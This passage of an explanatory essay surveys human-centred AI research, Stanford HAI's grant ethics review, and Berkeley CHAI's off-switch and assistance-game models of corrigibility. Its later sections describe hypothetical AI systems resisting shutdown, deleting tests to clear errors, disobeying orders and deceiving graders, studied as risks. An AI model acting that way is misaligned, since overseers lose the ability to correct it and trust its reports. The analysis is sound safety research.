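Nielsen used to think that people would keep both agency and the job of judging which results are good, but he now expects AI to judge results better than people within a few years. He still reserves agency for people, along with persuading one another in person.

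Xu also wants people in charge, but for nearly the opposite reason. Unlike Nielsen's argument, Xu's depends on AI remaining bad at some things. Xu writes that in the foreseeable future AI alone won't be able to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations, so people must stay involved. Xu also claims that machine learning cannot understand causes or predict the effects of actions. That is hard to reconcile with agents that repair software, since repairing code involves predicting what a change will do.

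Its weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Engineers train a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever earns a high score, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can pick up habits that nobody intended. Even without an animal's drives, a model that has learned to please whoever grades it could seem perfectly obedient while misleading its owner about how the work went.

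It is also unclear how much agency is worth without judgement. Suppose the overnight agent recommends a new payment company, and its advice on such things has been better than the engineer's for two years. The engineer can still refuse, but refusing has usually been a mistake, so a sensible engineer will refuse less and less often. Eventually approval becomes a formality and the machine is in effect making the decision, even though nobody has taken it away from the engineer.

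### How much room the reviews give to safety and control

Capel and Brereton (2023), in a critical review of peer-reviewed work, mapped the papers that mention "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or variations on them. They found considerable ambiguity about what the approach involves. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), their map has four clusters: explainable AI, ways to design and evaluate AI, human teaming with AI, and ethical AI. Neither safety nor control has its own cluster, but research on either could appear in any of the four. For example, work on explainable AI may help a doctor catch a mistake in a diagnosis.

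About two-thirds of the papers in a review by Schmager and colleagues never define human-centred AI. The reviewers searched Scopus in July 2022, found 215 records, and kept 109 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts of those that looked relevant. Among the papers that did define the term, safety came up mainly through Shneiderman's definition, under which systems should be "reliable, safe, and trustworthy". Andreas Holzinger's definition also mentions safety. Mark Riedl defines human-centred AI as designing intelligent systems "with awareness that they are part of a larger system" of people, such as users, operators and clients, which is an awareness most developers would say they have.

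Schmager and colleagues then wrote a definition of their own, in which people's needs and values show up mainly as augmentation and control. By control they mean governing and managing AI so that it operates ethically and safely. Two years later, in *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025), the same three researchers sorted the elements of the approach into purposes, values and properties:

| Kind of element | What it includes |
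|---|---|
| Purposes | Augmentation, AI autonomy, automation |
| Values | Ethics, safety, performance |
| Properties | Oversight, comprehension, integrity |

The review lists safety on the same level as performance. Control no longer appears under that name, and the nearest element is oversight, although researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Surprisingly, the review also lists AI autonomy as a purpose of human-centred AI, alongside augmentation. A review has to report what people write, so including autonomy isn't an endorsement of autonomous machines. Still, someone building an autonomous system and someone opposed to it can both find support in the literature on human-centred AI.

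Safety is less visible in Pyae's survey. It is not one of the 26 attributes that respondents rated, and appears only in the descriptions of other attributes, such as "human needs" and "human well-being". "Human control" came thirteenth in the ratings, behind "user-friendliness" and "usability", and respondents disagreed about it more than about any other attribute except "human emotions". The list also includes "human-centric design" and "human-centered design principles", which makes its account of human-centred AI partly circular.

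Respondents did not rate safety separately, so the survey can't show how much they cared about it. They may have had it in mind when they gave "human values" the top score. Pyae also acknowledges that the study under-represents end users and policymakers. End users, who are often the people harmed when a system goes wrong, might have ranked control higher than the professionals did, or lower if they mostly wanted convenience.

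### Guest: all AI is already human-centred

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks better wording would not fix these definitions. Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that AI is human-centred and "cannot be any other way", because it always involves human thinking. People use it, supply its data, write its programs and correct its output.

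Guest's alternative has two steps. The first is to ask whether a machine seems to do some of a person's mental work. If it does, Guest calls the relationship between them AI, so an abacus and an alarm clock count as well as a chatbot. The second step is to ask what the relationship does to people's thinking. Guest distinguishes three results:

- **Enhancement** is beneficial. The person gains a skill, as people do when they learn to use an abacus.
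- **Replacement** is neutral. The machine takes over some of the work and people's abilities stay much as they were.
- **Displacement** is harmful. People lose a skill or never acquire it, and the machine hides the labour of the people who keep it running.

Guest uses a pocket calculator as an example. Adding is mental work, so using a calculator to add passes the first step. In the second step, a child who can read numbers and press the buttons but hasn't learned to add can use the calculator to avoid learning. When the numbers are too long for the display, the child needs help from somebody who can add. This is displacement, and it is why schools keep calculators away from young children. An adult who knows arithmetic loses almost nothing by using the same calculator, saves time and can check the answer. Guest's table labels this replacement.

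Most definitions don't distinguish between replacing people and displacing them. Researchers and companies, including IBM, promise to augment people rather than do either. Guest separates the two by asking whether people keep the skill. This matters for safety because somebody may have to take over when a machine fails. Guest quotes Valentina Ponomareva, who trained as a Soviet cosmonaut, on this danger. No automatic system is perfectly reliable, and a cosmonaut who has only watched the controls is less likely to do the right thing in an emergency.

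The labels are not entirely consistent, since Guest describes the adult's calculator as "likely enhancement" in the text but lists it as replacement in the table. Calling replacement neutral can also overlook people other than the user. Guest's example is the alarm clock, which did the same job for the people it woke but ended the trade of "knocker-uppers" such as Mary Smith, who woke London dockers in 1931.

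Supporters of human-centred AI have a good answer to Guest's main charge. A person can be involved in a machine without benefiting from it. Guest brings up the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured from the late 18th century with a human player hidden in its cabinet. The player was literally at the centre of the machine, but nobody would say that its maker designed it around the player's needs. Guest relies on the same distinction when separating beneficial relationships from harmful ones. Guest's scheme therefore works better as a rival account of what human-centred AI should achieve than as proof that the phrase is empty. Guest more or less treats it that way, and asks the field to recognise displacement and act on it.

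Guest's verdict on current AI is also questionable. Guest classes language models that write essays, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement in every case, but one of the studies Guest cites suggests a more mixed answer. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. One group had an ordinary chatbot, and another had a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice and held back the answers. Both did better during practice. When the researchers took the AI away for a test, the first group scored 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it, but the second group suffered almost no harm. By Guest's own method, the same underlying model displaced a skill in the first group but not in the second.

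### Which human?

Mark Ryan, whose counts helped to date the phrase's spread, also objects to the idea of the human behind it. Ryan draws on *The Order of Things* (1966), in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "man", as the modern sciences understand him, is a recent invention. On Foucault's account, European thinkers did not treat human beings both as the ones who know the world and as objects of study within it until around the end of the 18th century, and this idea could also come to an end.

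Ryan sees AI in a similar way. People build it from human knowledge and "the human way of experiencing the world", then use much of it to analyse human beings. If Foucault is right, the technology helps to shape what people think a human being is, so "the human" is not a fixed point around which anyone could centre it. For example, a company might sell software that scores job applicants for "resilience". Managers would start to look for resilience, applicants would learn to display it, and the company could then claim to have built its product around what people are really like.

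The best reply to Ryan's criticism is that a rule can protect people without a timeless definition of humanity. For decades, carmakers tested seat belts mainly with dummies built like an average man, so "the driver" meant a particular kind of driver, as Foucault might have expected. American crash records later showed that women wearing belts were more likely than men to be badly hurt in comparable crashes. The sensible response was to test with more kinds of body, which didn't require anyone to define a driver first. Ryan's criticism is therefore stronger against the bare phrase "human-centred" than against a rule that specifies who is at risk and of what.

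*A plea for inhuman-centred AI* (2024) draws on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to criticise human-centred AI. It also aims to repair the idea by making room for sides of human life such as vulnerability and the capacity for something new.

A third critique starts from the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt. For *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI*, its authors analysed prominent texts in the field and found five characteristics in the way those texts picture "the human". Examples are easy to find in the work described so far:

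| Characteristic | What it takes for granted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | People are much the same everywhere | A single entry for "human values" in Pyae's list |
| Individualism | The human is one person | Shneiderman's user at a control panel |
| Instrumentalism | Technology is a means to that person's ends | "Just a tool" |
| Psychologism | What matters about people is how their minds work | Xu's model of noticing, understanding and predicting |
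| Exceptionalism | Human beings have a special status | The European expert group's "unique and inalienable moral status" |

Arendt thought of human existence as essentially political, in that people live among others who differ from them and settle how to live by speaking and acting together. On this view, Shneiderman and Xu both leave something out by concentrating on the person in charge. Suppose the engineer tells the overnight agent to make the shop's refund page harder to find. The agent does so, logs the change and could reverse it at any time. The engineer has full control and sees no problem. But the customers who can't get their money back are also human, and the engineer's ability to undo the change doesn't help them.

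Researchers in the field have a partial answer. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* recounts that designers following an approach called value-sensitive design were already expected in the 1990s to consider people who are affected by a system but never use it. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow, Andolina et al., 2023), whose co-authors include both Shneiderman and Xu, lists governance and oversight among its six challenges. So the two sides of the teammate dispute agree that the user's control isn't enough. But a list of challenges doesn't give the customers a say in what the agent may do, which is what Arendt would have cared about.

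Exceptionalism is easier to defend, at least when people are compared with machines. The belief that people matter more than an agent's task is a good reason to switch the agent off when it endangers somebody. Exceptionalism is harder to defend when people are compared with animals, and the case for human control doesn't require believing that animals don't matter.

### The overnight agent as a colleague

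Teaming gives designers more to build from than the critiques do, so the first three questions are worth asking about it. In discussing teaming, Xu is mainly concerned that people will lose control of an AI system while it is operating. Xu also worries about biased results, excessive reliance on AI and the loss of human skills, but those concerns apply to nearly every kind of AI. Teaming is meant to prevent a loss of control by having people lead and make the final decisions, and by keeping each partner aware of what the other is doing. It rules out fully autonomous systems, with no person in authority over them. It allows machines to start work without being asked and, unlike Shneiderman's programme, allows people to regard them as colleagues.

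The overnight agent could therefore detect at midnight that the checkout page had slowed down and investigate, even though the engineer's list of faults didn't mention it. But under the firm's setup, the agent and the engineer are hardly a team overnight. The agent has no information about whether the engineer is awake, and its changes go live before the engineer can make the final decision.

The agent fails Xu's 2025 wording, which requires human intervention. A defender could argue that it meets the looser 2026 wording because the engineer's authority continues overnight, as a ship's captain remains in command while asleep. But unlike a captain, the engineer has left no orders about when they must be woken.

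The obvious remedy is for the firm to write such orders. An agent designed as a supertool would stop at its limit and wait until morning, while one designed as a collaborator would phone the engineer. It would have to explain to someone it had just woken what it had found, what it proposed to do and how long the decision could wait. Customers would get urgent repairs sooner, and the engineer would make the important decisions before they took effect. But the agent has to recognise when a decision is important enough to justify a call. If it has misunderstood its task, it may delete the orders table without recognising that it should call first.

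## Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and similar institutes

Shneiderman and Xu use "human-centred AI" to mean ways of designing machines. Universities also use the phrase in the names of institutes that fund research, teach and advise governments. The best known is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, or Stanford HAI.

The idea for Stanford's institute came up in the summer of 2016, in a conversation between the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost. As they recall in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li had noticed that nearly all the people building AI came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. She wanted philosophers, historians and behavioural scientists to help shape the technology. The institute opened in March 2019 and was already funding about 50 projects.

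### Three principles

The founders set three principles, one for each letter of "HAI". The institute still lists all three on Stanford HAI's *About* page, in slightly different words:

| Letter | March 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H | Study and forecast AI's human impact, and guide its development accordingly | Human impact should guide AI |
| A | AI applications should augment human capabilities, not replace humans | AI should augment people rather than replace them |
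| I | Develop intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence" | AI should take its inspiration from human intelligence |

The institute's founders apparently used two versions of the line about intelligence in 2019 and later settled on the less ambitious one. The more ambitious version sets a target, a machine that matches a person, while the other is only about where researchers should look for ideas. The notice for the institute's opening symposium used the less ambitious version, and so did Etchemendy at the launch, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019).

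The ambitious version conflicts with Shneiderman's call to stop designing machines that imitate people. He made this case in a talk at the institute seven months after it opened, and the notice for the talk argued against emphasising "autonomous machines and humanoid robots as team partners".

The seriousness of the conflict depends on what researchers borrow from human intelligence. At the launch, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that children generalise well from a few examples, which was difficult for AI. A program that learned to recognise a rare tumour from ten scans would have something in common with a child. Shneiderman would object to a bedside robot with a sympathetic face, but he would have no reason to object to this program, because it wouldn't act like a person.

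The ambitious version is also hard to reconcile with the principle of augmentation, because a machine as subtle as a person could do most of that person's job. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the institute's Digital Economy Lab, similarly warned in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI built to match people encourages employers to replace them, and that workers then lose bargaining power.

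A tool that helps its user may still replace somebody else. Brynjolfsson's lab used data from 5,179 customer support agents to study the effects of an AI assistant their company had introduced. According to Stanford University's *A leap for humankind*, productivity rose by 14 per cent on average, novices gained most, and agents stayed at the company longer. At that average productivity, an employer with a fixed number of customers could serve them with about 12 per cent fewer agents, so the assistant could augment some agents while others lost their jobs.

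### A bigger institute under the same name

Stanford has since brought much of its other AI research under the institute's name, including the Stanford AI Lab, which joined in February 2025. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded the lab in 1963, while Engelbart was working on augmentation at the nearby Stanford Research Institute. Stanford University's *Carlos Guestrin to lead Stanford AI Lab as it joins forces* (2025) lists computer vision and robotics among the fields in which the lab did pioneering work. The institute's name owes more to Engelbart than to McCarthy, but it now also covers a lab with a long history in computer vision and robotics.

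In May 2026 the institute merged with Stanford Data Science, which brought a powerful computing cluster called Marlowe. The combined organisation kept the HAI name, and the university's president, Jonathan Levin, calls it "the front door for AI at Stanford" in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). The director is James Landay, one of HAI's founders and a specialist in human-computer interaction.

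An institute that serves as the entry point for AI at Stanford has to include nearly everyone who works on it. The same announcement cites astronomers' use of machine learning to find planets around other stars as an example of AI research. This is good science, but it is human-centred only in the sense that people want to know the answer. As the institute broadens, its name increasingly indicates where people study AI at Stanford rather than how they study it.

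### Users, communities and society

Landay is trying to narrow the meaning of "human-centred AI". He insisted on putting "human-centered" in the institute's name and, as Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024) recounts, he didn't mind at first that colleagues understood it differently. Later he decided that the institute would be more effective if they agreed. In his view, AI researchers who pick a worthy subject such as health aren't doing human-centred work unless they also consider the effects on doctors, patients and society. A sociologist who studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after their employer has installed it isn't doing human-centred work either.

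Landay's definition requires designers to consider users, communities and society from the beginning of a project. The abstract of one of his talks, in Bay Area Science's *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough*, gives a method for each. Designers study what users need and can do, then test and improve the design with them. They involve affected communities early enough for them to influence the system. They also forecast the system's effects on society and try to soften them throughout the project.

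*“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (Landay, 2025), a set of slides for a Stanford class, applies the definition to self-driving cars. The user is the driver, and the community includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. At the level of a city or region, Landay asks whether to "build better public transit instead". This question goes further than Shneiderman and Xu, who mostly discuss how to build a machine.

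The definition also covers the earlier case of the hidden refund page, where the engineer had full control of the overnight agent but the customers were worse off. Those customers are part of the community, so the firm should have involved them.

However, consulting people doesn't settle how much a machine may do alone. Landay's slides include ideas from design workshops where older adults had to imagine a talking device that monitors their health. One suggestion was a set of buttons, including a red one to "stop everything" and a yellow one to "resume life". Another was a doorway detector that would register how much money a carer brought in and stop them from leaving with more. Shneiderman would approve of the buttons, but the detector would detain people on its own judgement.

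Landay says that designers who work at all three levels are "less likely to produce AI systems that have a negative impact on society". This is worded as a safety claim, but the "negative impact" could be pollution, unemployment or a rise in loneliness. To test it, researchers would have to choose one such harm and compare projects that used the method with similar projects that didn't.

### Paying for machines that act alone

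The institute does fund work on systems that act without waiting for a person. One of its large Hoffman-Yee grants supports an exoskeleton, a wearable robotic frame that predicts when an older person is about to fall and adjusts their step to prevent it. It has to act before the wearer can react, so it belongs with airbags and pacemakers in Shneiderman's scheme.

A smaller "seed" grant paid for software that helps to find forced labour in the Brazilian Amazon. It looks for the large charcoal ovens that mark active deforestation sites, which routinely use forced labour and often move before inspectors arrive. According to Stanford University, the team is working with Brazilian prosecutors on a version that would search for sites and alert investigators automatically. People would still decide whether to send a rescue party.

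Neither project is unusual. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals, lists "robotics and automation" as a possible topic under the principle of augmenting people. The institute also expressed particular interest in robotics for its large grants that year, according to its *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*. Treating automation as augmentation makes some sense, since the exoskeleton automates part of keeping one's balance so that the wearer can walk further. But if automating a small task can augment a person in a larger one, the principle excludes very little.

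### The Ethics and Society Review

The institute has the most power over researchers when they apply for its grants. At the institute's 2019 launch, Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, complained that AI had no review process like the one in social science. In 2020 a group of Stanford scholars set up such a process, the Ethics and Society Review, and the institute made it a condition of its grants.

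American universities already had institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. Federal rules tell these boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. An AI project that experiments on nobody may therefore escape review altogether, even if the finished system could harm millions of people. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how the new process fills this gap:

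1. Researchers attach a short statement to their grant proposal. It sets out the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on their merits and passes on those it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one. They come from fields such as anthropology, medicine, philosophy and computer science. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
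4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond, several times if necessary.
5. The panel makes a recommendation. The institute keeps the final decision, but it releases no money until the process is complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked 16 teams to respond, including all six that had applied for large grants, and eventually supported every project. This could mean the panel was lenient or that its questions were effective. Bernstein and colleagues wanted it to coach researchers and recommend rejection only as a last resort.

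In one case, a team planned to build AI tutors and wrote that it would offer "fully autonomous education" only where there was no human option. The panel asked how the tutors could help teachers rather than replace them. The team then committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present. This limits the system's autonomy, and anyone who visited the classroom could check it.

Another team was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer might use to spy on staff. The team eventually promised to protect its own data and to explain the sensors' privacy features in every paper it published. The panel accepted this, although an employer who copied the sensors could leave those features out.

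Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey about the review. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change, though one was considering reorganising a whole project around privacy. These findings are self-reports from people who had just won grants, and nobody measured how they thought about ethics beforehand.

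In early statements, researchers tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing the risk. Researchers also asked for more guidance, and by 2024 there was a template with prompts, such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned in use.

In November 2024, Stanford HAI and the review's organisers told the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding at stake (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, worsening inequality in 60 per cent and errors by the AI itself in 34 per cent. The seven common risks listed did not include loss of human control, though panellists may have counted some cases of it as errors.

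The submission also describes an imaginary team that is building an AI system to advise doctors. The team worries that doctors will rely on the system too much and promises to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" them, which is one of the institute's own three principles. The panel might well reply that the principle is insufficient on its own and ask how the design would put it into practice. The people who run the institute's ethics review don't accept the principle as a safeguard until a team has turned it into a specific feature of the system.

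The figure for misuse complicates Landay's case for making openness the institute's defining commitment. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), he argues that people can't tell whether AI systems are "safe or harmful" without knowing what is in them. But the review's organisers warn that misuse is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the laboratory. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, which would help regulators but also anyone trying to poison people. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the organisers for more help. The organisers then began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

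The review is still in use. Applicants for the seed grants due on 18 August 2026 had to include a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendation was one of the criteria for choosing winners. Under Stanford HAI's call, winners must report on their findings, impact and publications, but not on whether they kept the promises in their statement. Bernstein and colleagues had intended to check on projects through annual grant reports. Without such a check, the review has more control over researchers' plans than over what they build.

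### Missions at other institutes

Other institutes have missions about as broad as Stanford's. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme in which Utrecht University is a partner. HumanE AI Net is a network of European universities and companies that began work in 2020 with EU funding. The Human Technology Institute is part of the University of Technology Sydney.

| Institute | Its aim, in brief | What the aim implies about machines acting alone |
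|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Advance humanity through AI and data science | Nothing specific |
| Hybrid Intelligence Centre | Combine human and machine intelligence to expand the human intellect, not replace it | Machines should work with people |
| HumanE AI Net | Build AI that enhances people's abilities and respects their autonomy | Machines shouldn't override people's choices |
| Human Technology Institute | Apply human values to new technology | Nothing specific |

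The Dutch aim is close to Xu's idea of teaming. The European aim is to protect people's autonomy, which is compatible with a good deal of autonomy for machines. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI has a much more specific technical programme, which aims to develop machines that defer to people.

It would be unfair to fault these institutes for leaving safety claims out of their mission statements. A medical school can promise to improve human health without saying what dose of a drug is safe. A mission also has to leave room for researchers who disagree, including those who build autonomous machines to find out how they fail. Precise claims belong in the research. In 2022, for instance, the Sydney institute published a model law for facial recognition that set different duties for different levels of risk.

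This defence is weaker when an institute wants others to adopt its meaning. Stanford HAI runs a programme for companies, and Landay hopes to influence them on "what human-centered AI should be" (Stanford HAI, 2024). Companies can adopt the institute's meaning only if they can tell when they are falling short of it.

### If the overnight agent needed a grant

Stanford HAI is concerned about several harms, including bias, misuse, inequality and job loss. It tries to prevent them through research into AI's effects, Landay's design method and the Ethics and Society Review. It doesn't rule out any type of system. Under the review, a project can lose its grant if its plans for reducing risk are too weak, but anyone who doesn't apply for a grant isn't subject to it.

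The institute's principles do not forbid the overnight agent. The firm could say the agent augments the engineer, who no longer has to fix every fault by hand, but a night-shift programmer who lost a job to it would call it a replacement. Under Landay's method, the firm would have talked to customers and other staff before switching the agent on, and might have asked whether the repairs needed to happen at night.

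If a Stanford team applied for a grant to build the agent, the panel would probably ask what happens when it deletes something important. The panel would want the team to commit to a safeguard in the design, such as a backup that the agent can't change or delete, or a person's approval before changes go live. With such a commitment, the project would very likely get the grant. The firm isn't applying for a grant, so it can run the agent without answering the panel's question.

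## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI: machines that defer to people

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) want an AI system itself to have a reason to check with a person before it acts. Stanford's ethics panel, by comparison, asks researchers what will happen if their system goes wrong. CHAI is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with members at several other universities. Its mission is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

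Ryan lists the centre among the universities that promote human-centred AI, and it fits in several ways. Its researchers start from what people want, draw on the social sciences, and object to machines that pursue a goal regardless of the effect on people. But they don't share Shneiderman's aim of keeping a person in charge of what the machine does. CHAI expects that machines will probably become more capable than people at a wide range of tasks, and that people won't be able to predict what they will come up with. People can't direct a machine step by step without foreseeing the steps, so the centre looks for ways to make machines safe when they act alone. Surveys that group institutions by their stated concern for people put the centre beside Shneiderman despite this disagreement about autonomy.

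### Three principles

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the centre, traces the danger to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that people can almost never state their objectives completely and correctly, and that these errors and omissions matter more as machines become more capable. He compares the problem to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. If the overnight agent cleared the errors by deleting the tests, it would likewise do what it was told but not what its user wanted.

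A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist correction. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid its off switch because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, even if it has no fear of death.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
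2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

Russell's earlier version of the first principle, published in Scientific American in 2016, adds that the machine "has no purpose of its own". The third principle covers choices, commands, requests, permissions and even a person's failure to act. An instruction is therefore evidence about the objective rather than the objective itself. For example, a request to clear the test errors is evidence that somebody wants working code.

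### The assistance game

Russell and three colleagues expressed the principles mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call their model an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same world and share a single reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, written as θ (theta), which only the person knows. The machine starts with a "prior", a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises those probabilities as it observes what the person does.

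To solve the game is to find the behaviour for both players that makes their expected total reward as large as possible:

E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

Here s is the state of the world at time t, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Because its reward depends on θ, the machine does better when it learns what the person prefers. It may learn by asking, watching, or trying something small and seeing whether the person reverses it.

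The usual way to train chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really prefers (θ), and their approval is only evidence about θ, so a machine gains nothing by tricking them into approving bad work.

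### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether such a machine would let people switch it off. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

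Suppose the overnight agent could change the shop's payment code. It calculates a 0.6 probability that the change is worth +10 to the firm and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. The engineer knows which value is correct.

| Choice | If the change is good (0.6) | If the change is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the engineer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

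Deferring is best because the engineer lets the good change through and stops the bad one. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action, acting is worth E[U], the average of U. Switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], because a human who knows U allows the action only when it does some good. It is always true that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

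For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be smaller than 0 or the average of U. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

In the table, the agent would never act without permission anyway, because it expects a loss. A machine that expects to gain by acting is more worrying. If the probability of a good change rises to 0.8, acting at once is worth 4 on average, but deferring is worth 8. The agent still does better by leaving its off switch alone, because the engineer would block a bad change, removing the one-in-five chance of losing 20.

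The argument works only if the machine treats the human's decision as information about whether its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human who presses the off switch with lightning that cuts the power. Lightning is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one, so the machine has no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the engineer make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. The agent gets the benefit of a good change only when the engineer correctly allows it, and suffers the loss from a bad one whenever the engineer wrongly allows it. Deferring is then worth

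0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This beats switching off only while e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An engineer phoned in the middle of the night can probably keep e below that level.

The limit is stricter for the agent that gives its change a 0.8 chance of being good. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting without permission only if the engineer's error rate, e, is below 1/3. So a confident machine with an unreliable supervisor can lose its incentive to defer.

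Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result and think it is sometimes right. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Their version of the game assumes that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, which is a more favourable assumption about human judgement than a constant error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

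A machine that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it is certain that the value is +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e). If it is certain that the value is −20, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth −20e. In both cases deferring is no better, even if the engineer never errs. This is harmless when the machine is right, but it can be certain and wrong, and it then has no incentive to let the engineer correct it.

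Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The basic game also ignores the burden of answering questions, which would be heavy for the engineer if the agent asked about every comma.

### A machine that is wrong about what it doesn't know

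In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the game rules out by assumption the situation in which people most need an off switch. An incorrigible machine is one that won't let people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's value advises the machine. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54.

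The faulty machine is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. This leads to the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average score by 2.5, more than all the other cases combined can add to it. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the machine calculates that shutting down would mean giving up a gain.

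Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can now advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does anything else, which yields 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the machine can avoid situations in which a person can give the order. Carey prefers safety that depends on one small, carefully checked part, because a designer is more likely to get that right than an entire prior.

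Some of the centre's own researchers had already studied wrong models in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). They proved that when people sometimes give poor orders, a robot that works out their preferences can do better than one that follows every order, because it disobeys the poor ones. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

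This holds only if the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose the overnight agent's model of the firm covers speed and cost but leaves out customers' privacy. The engineer orders a change that protects people's addresses but makes the shop slower and more expensive to run. The order makes no sense under any preferences the agent's model can represent, so the agent treats it as a mistake and ignores it. Milli and colleagues found that robots disobey too much when their models lack relevant features, and obey too much when their models include irrelevant ones. They therefore recommend richer models and robots that err towards obedience. They also suggest that a robot that disobeys early on should treat this as a sign that its model is incomplete and go back to following orders.

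Carey answers that a machine built to detect some kinds of error will remain incorrigible when it has others. This seems right, and it limits what the theorem guarantees. The theorem shows that a correctly designed machine will accept being switched off, but people need the switch most when the design contains a mistake.

### When the machine knows more than the human

Even a perfect design may not be enough. In the original game, the human knows everything that matters, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the machine have different information. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI doesn't know this, but it can tell which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not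 running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

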